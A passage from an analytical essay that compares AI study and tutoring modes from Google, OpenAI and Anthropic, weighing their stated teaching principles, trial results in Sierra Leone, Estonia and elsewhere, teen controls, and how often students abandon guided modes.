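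Google used the scores in its marketing. Heymans called Gemini 2.5 the world's leading model for learning, and Google makes a similar claim on its LearnLM page above a summary of the panel comparison. Raters in that comparison preferred Gemini's teaching to that of four competitors, which supports a narrower claim.

OpenAI said that it had written study mode's instructions with "teachers, scientists, and pedagogy experts". It didn't name them, say how many there were or explain how much of the text was theirs. It also didn't describe a rubric or publish any scores. The announcement quoted three college students who liked the tool. One said she had spent three hours on a technical idea she had tried to learn many times before, and finally understood it "well enough to feel confident". Her comment is a student rating and, like the confidence of students in the Harvard physics lectures, may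 not reflect how much she learned.

Anthropic named institutions instead of individual experts. Northeastern University was its first university design partner, with an agreement covering 50,000 students and staff on 13 campuses. The London School of Economics and Champlain College in Vermont also signed up. Anthropic said it was working with Northeastern on good practice and new tools, but did not say whether any of the universities had helped design learning mode. Its announcement describes no rubric or evaluation, so it gives no evidence that one shaped the mode.

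### Similar principles under different names

The table compares the companies' stated aims with criteria from Google's rubric and MRBench. The entries for learning mode also draw on Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together*. "Not stated" means the company didn't list the aim in these descriptions, though its assistant may still behave that way.

| Rubric criterion | Guided Learning | Study mode | Learning mode |
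|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning (Google) | Open-ended questions | Active participation | Socratic questions |
| Cognitive load (Google) | Problems in small steps | Managing cognitive load | Not stated |
| Metacognition (Google) | Not stated by name | Metacognition and self-reflection | Not stated by name |
| Curiosity (Google) | Enjoyable exploration | Fostering curiosity | Not stated |
| Adapting to the learner (Google) | Explanations that fit the learner's needs | Lessons at the learner's level | Not stated |
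| Answer not revealed (MRBench) | Guidance before quick answers | Hints before answers | Guidance before solutions |
| Actionability (MRBench) | Not stated | Actionable feedback | Not stated |

OpenAI's list of behaviours is closer to Google's rubric than Google's own launch announcement is. Four of the five behaviours match Google's principles almost word for word, and OpenAI's description of personalised lessons covers the remaining principle. Google published its principles more than a year earlier, so OpenAI could have borrowed them. But OpenAI attributes its list to long-standing research on learning, and both companies could have taken these common ideas from the same textbooks.

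The clearest similarity between the study modes is that they hold back the answer. This is the easiest behaviour to describe to a worried parent or professor, so its wide use doesn't show that the companies had evidence it mattered most.

### Study mode before an exam

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) reports early results from a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off. The other two groups used versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways, and swapped versions when the subject changed. Each study session was meant to last 40 minutes.

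In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. This difference is relative, so if the control group averaged 60 out of 100, students with study mode would average about 69. In neuroscience, students with study mode scored slightly higher, but the difference could not be distinguished from zero. OpenAI says technical and onboarding problems reduced these students' study time. It compared everyone offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, regardless of how much they used it, which is the right comparison for a university deciding whether to provide access.

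But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics students may have benefited from the guiding questions or simply from having an AI that could explain the subject. In the Turkish trial, students who practised with a plain chatbot later did worse than those who used a guided one, which makes the guidance a plausible cause. However, those were high-school students doing mathematics. OpenAI could have tested the question directly by adding a group that used ordinary ChatGPT.

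The trial could also help to check a rubric, because OpenAI randomly assigned students to two versions of the tutor and has exam scores for both. If expert raters scored the conversations, the company could see whether the version they preferred also led to higher exam scores. It has compared each version with the control group, but its published summary doesn't compare the two versions with each other. Comparing one pair of tutors would provide only weak evidence about a rubric in general, though that is more than most benchmarks have.

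OpenAI has since described the results more favourably than the mixed findings justify. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) refers to "promising gains in student performance" without mentioning neuroscience. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, cited positive results in several randomised trials but declined to give numbers.

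OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* covers another trial from August 2026, in which researchers at Bocconi University found that access to ChatGPT improved students' work on a university assignment. The trial included more than 1,000 students, but it shouldn't count as evidence for study mode, because better work with access to ChatGPT doesn't show that guided study improves what students can do alone.

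### OpenAI's new measure of learning

OpenAI concluded from its trial that a single exam misses too much. It developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. The suite first finds "learning moments" in conversations, such as a student correcting an error. An automated grader scores each moment on whether the student achieved her objective and how closely the exchange followed good teaching principles. Other graders track qualities such as persistence in the same student over time. Students also take established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and schools can add exam results if they have them.

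By 2026 OpenAI was using tutoring rubrics, though it had not described one when it launched study mode. It also intends to use the suite's results to improve its models, which makes the graders' accuracy more important.

Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that responds to mixed results by inventing a new measure. That is reasonable, but so is OpenAI's complaint about exams, because one test taken soon after studying can't show what a student remembers months later. OpenAI's suite measures how accurately students recall material from earlier sessions, which is closer to a learning outcome than what most tutoring rubrics measure. The teaching scores are more doubtful. To find out whether they predict recall or exam results, OpenAI would need to keep them separate from both.

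Estonia offers a chance to do this, because OpenAI planned to study the suite there with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI says it has since made the suite part of its programme for national governments, whose first members also include Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan. A separate agreement gives Stanford researchers data from real classrooms to study which uses of ChatGPT improve academic learning (Stanford, 2025).

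### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Google's study mode, Guided Learning, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. In the Guided Learning lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote and ran the tests.

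Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher at the end, after adjustment for earlier results, which is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be anywhere from very small to large.

Gains also varied widely around the average. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but −0.08 SD in grade 7. The trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to conclude that younger students don't benefit. A school buying the tool for its weakest pupils still has reason to be careful.

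The classes with Gemini also used a new lesson structure and had students work in pairs. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. Teachers in the other classes had received the same training, which helps rule out the training itself as the cause. But no class followed the same lesson plan with ordinary Gemini, so the trial provides evidence for Guided Learning as part of a well-organised lesson and does not isolate the effect of its questions.

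An AI judge classified Gemini's messages in the transcripts, labelling 76.4% as guiding questions and only 2.1% as direct solutions. Google and Fab AI describe the conversations as having "high pedagogical quality". The trial produced both teaching scores and test scores, but students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match conversations with individual results. They plan to link tutoring moves to learning in future trials.

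### Students who could not switch it off

For the trial, Google and Fab AI set every account to run only in Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to ordinary Gemini in the same account to get an answer. A teacher was also in the room.

Students asked for solutions less often over the nine weeks in which schools ran the lessons. In the first week, 25.1% of messages came from conversations in which students mainly wanted a solution. That figure fell to 1.0% by the last week of November, then rose to 6.3% in the short final week. Students may have learned that asking for the answer didn't work, or teachers may have become better at writing the opening prompts that students typed in. Google also updated the model in November, but most of the decline had happened by then.

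Use was also high. Based on attendance records, 69.0% of students in the Guided Learning classes reached the requested 12 hours. Google and Fab AI contrast this with voluntary use of new educational tools, which they say often stays around 5%. The comparison favors Guided Learning because these students used it in timetabled lessons. Their attendance is weak evidence of how many would choose to use it for homework.

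### A disappearance and a return

Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, noted that study mode appeared to have been removed. OpenAI replied that users could still start it by typing a command such as "/study". The newsletter post *Another death in the AI-in-education family* recounts a debate in which James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, confirmed that ordinary users no longer had direct access. ChatGPT would instead detect when someone was studying and hold back the answer. National partners such as Estonia would keep the separate mode.

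Automatic detection could reach students who would never choose a study mode. It could also annoy adults who just want a fact, because the software has only a sentence or two to distinguish them from students.

OpenAI didn't rely on detection for long. By August, users could again select study mode from a menu, and universities that bought ChatGPT could offer a plug-in for guided tutoring, according to TechRadar's *Before you go back to school, set up these 5 ChatGPT tools*. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which lets a parent or teenager schedule Study Hours, when new conversations start in study mode. ChatGPT can also suggest switching to study mode if a teenager seems to be trying to avoid an assignment. Outside Study Hours, ordinary ChatGPT remains the default.

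Google kept Guided Learning. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), published in June, lists it among the company's education tools, alongside the newer Study Notebooks.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested the teen and ordinary versions of ChatGPT in about 4,000 interactions. Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) reports that teenagers could easily turn study mode off. Even with it on, a pop-up offering to show the answer often appeared. Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's AI assessments, said that the button "shortcuts the process of learning". A year earlier, OpenAI's launch announcement had quoted him calling features like study mode a positive step.

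OpenAI disputed the organisation's methods, mainly because it thinks technical errors affected the tests of safety alerts. It defended study mode's design as a way to give students agency in their learning.

### The decision to leave

In a Common Sense survey reported by Education Week, 70% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI for homework help. Of those, 63% had used it to get answers to assignments, or about 44% of all the teenagers surveyed.

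An expert rater who reads a study mode transcript sees only the guided part of the session. If the student gives up after two questions and asks ordinary ChatGPT for the solution, the rater can still give the tutor full marks for withholding it. The rater may not see the pop-up either, since it isn't one of the tutor's messages.

This matters more than low use of a separate tutor, because a student who leaves a study mode doesn't necessarily go back to her textbook. She may go to an assistant that does the work for her. If *s* is the share of students who stay, the average effect of offering the mode is roughly

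$$\text{average effect} = s \times \text{effect of guided help} + (1 - s) \times \text{effect of ordinary chat}$$

Suppose ordinary chat lowers exam scores by 0.2 SD compared with studying without AI, about the loss in the Turkish trial. A strict mode raises scores by 0.3 SD among students who stay with it, but only 40% do, and the rest return to ordinary chat. Its average effect is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2, or zero. A gentler mode that sometimes shows a worked solution raises scores by only 0.2 SD but keeps 70% of students, so its average effect is +0.08 SD. The figures for the two modes are invented, and the formula assumes that the same kinds of students stay with each. But the strict mode could still score higher on a rubric that rewards withholding answers, even though students would learn more from the gentler one.

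Students sometimes have good reason to leave study mode. A student who has understood the method may only want to check her result, and a beginner may need a worked example that the tutor keeps withholding. OpenAI's argument about agency is strongest in these cases and weaker when a button offers the answer before the student has tried anything.

Schools and parents have more control than they did in 2025, but the controls are easy to get around. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that administrators of some university and school accounts can require study mode, but the requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). Study Hours have the same gaps and also leave existing conversations unchanged, so a teenager can continue an old chat. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, teenagers can also disconnect their accounts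 from their parents', though ChatGPT then notifies the parents. ChatGPT's settings also can't stop teenagers from using a different chatbot.

Companies that offer study modes could use their own logs to count how often students switch the mode off, and to check what the tutor had just done and whether the student then asked ordinary chat the same question. OpenAI didn't publish the share of students who turn study mode on or the share who leave it, either when it reported its trial in March 2026 or when it launched the teen version in August. To find out whether leaving harms learning, a company could randomly assign students to a mode they can switch off or one they can't, then test both groups without AI.
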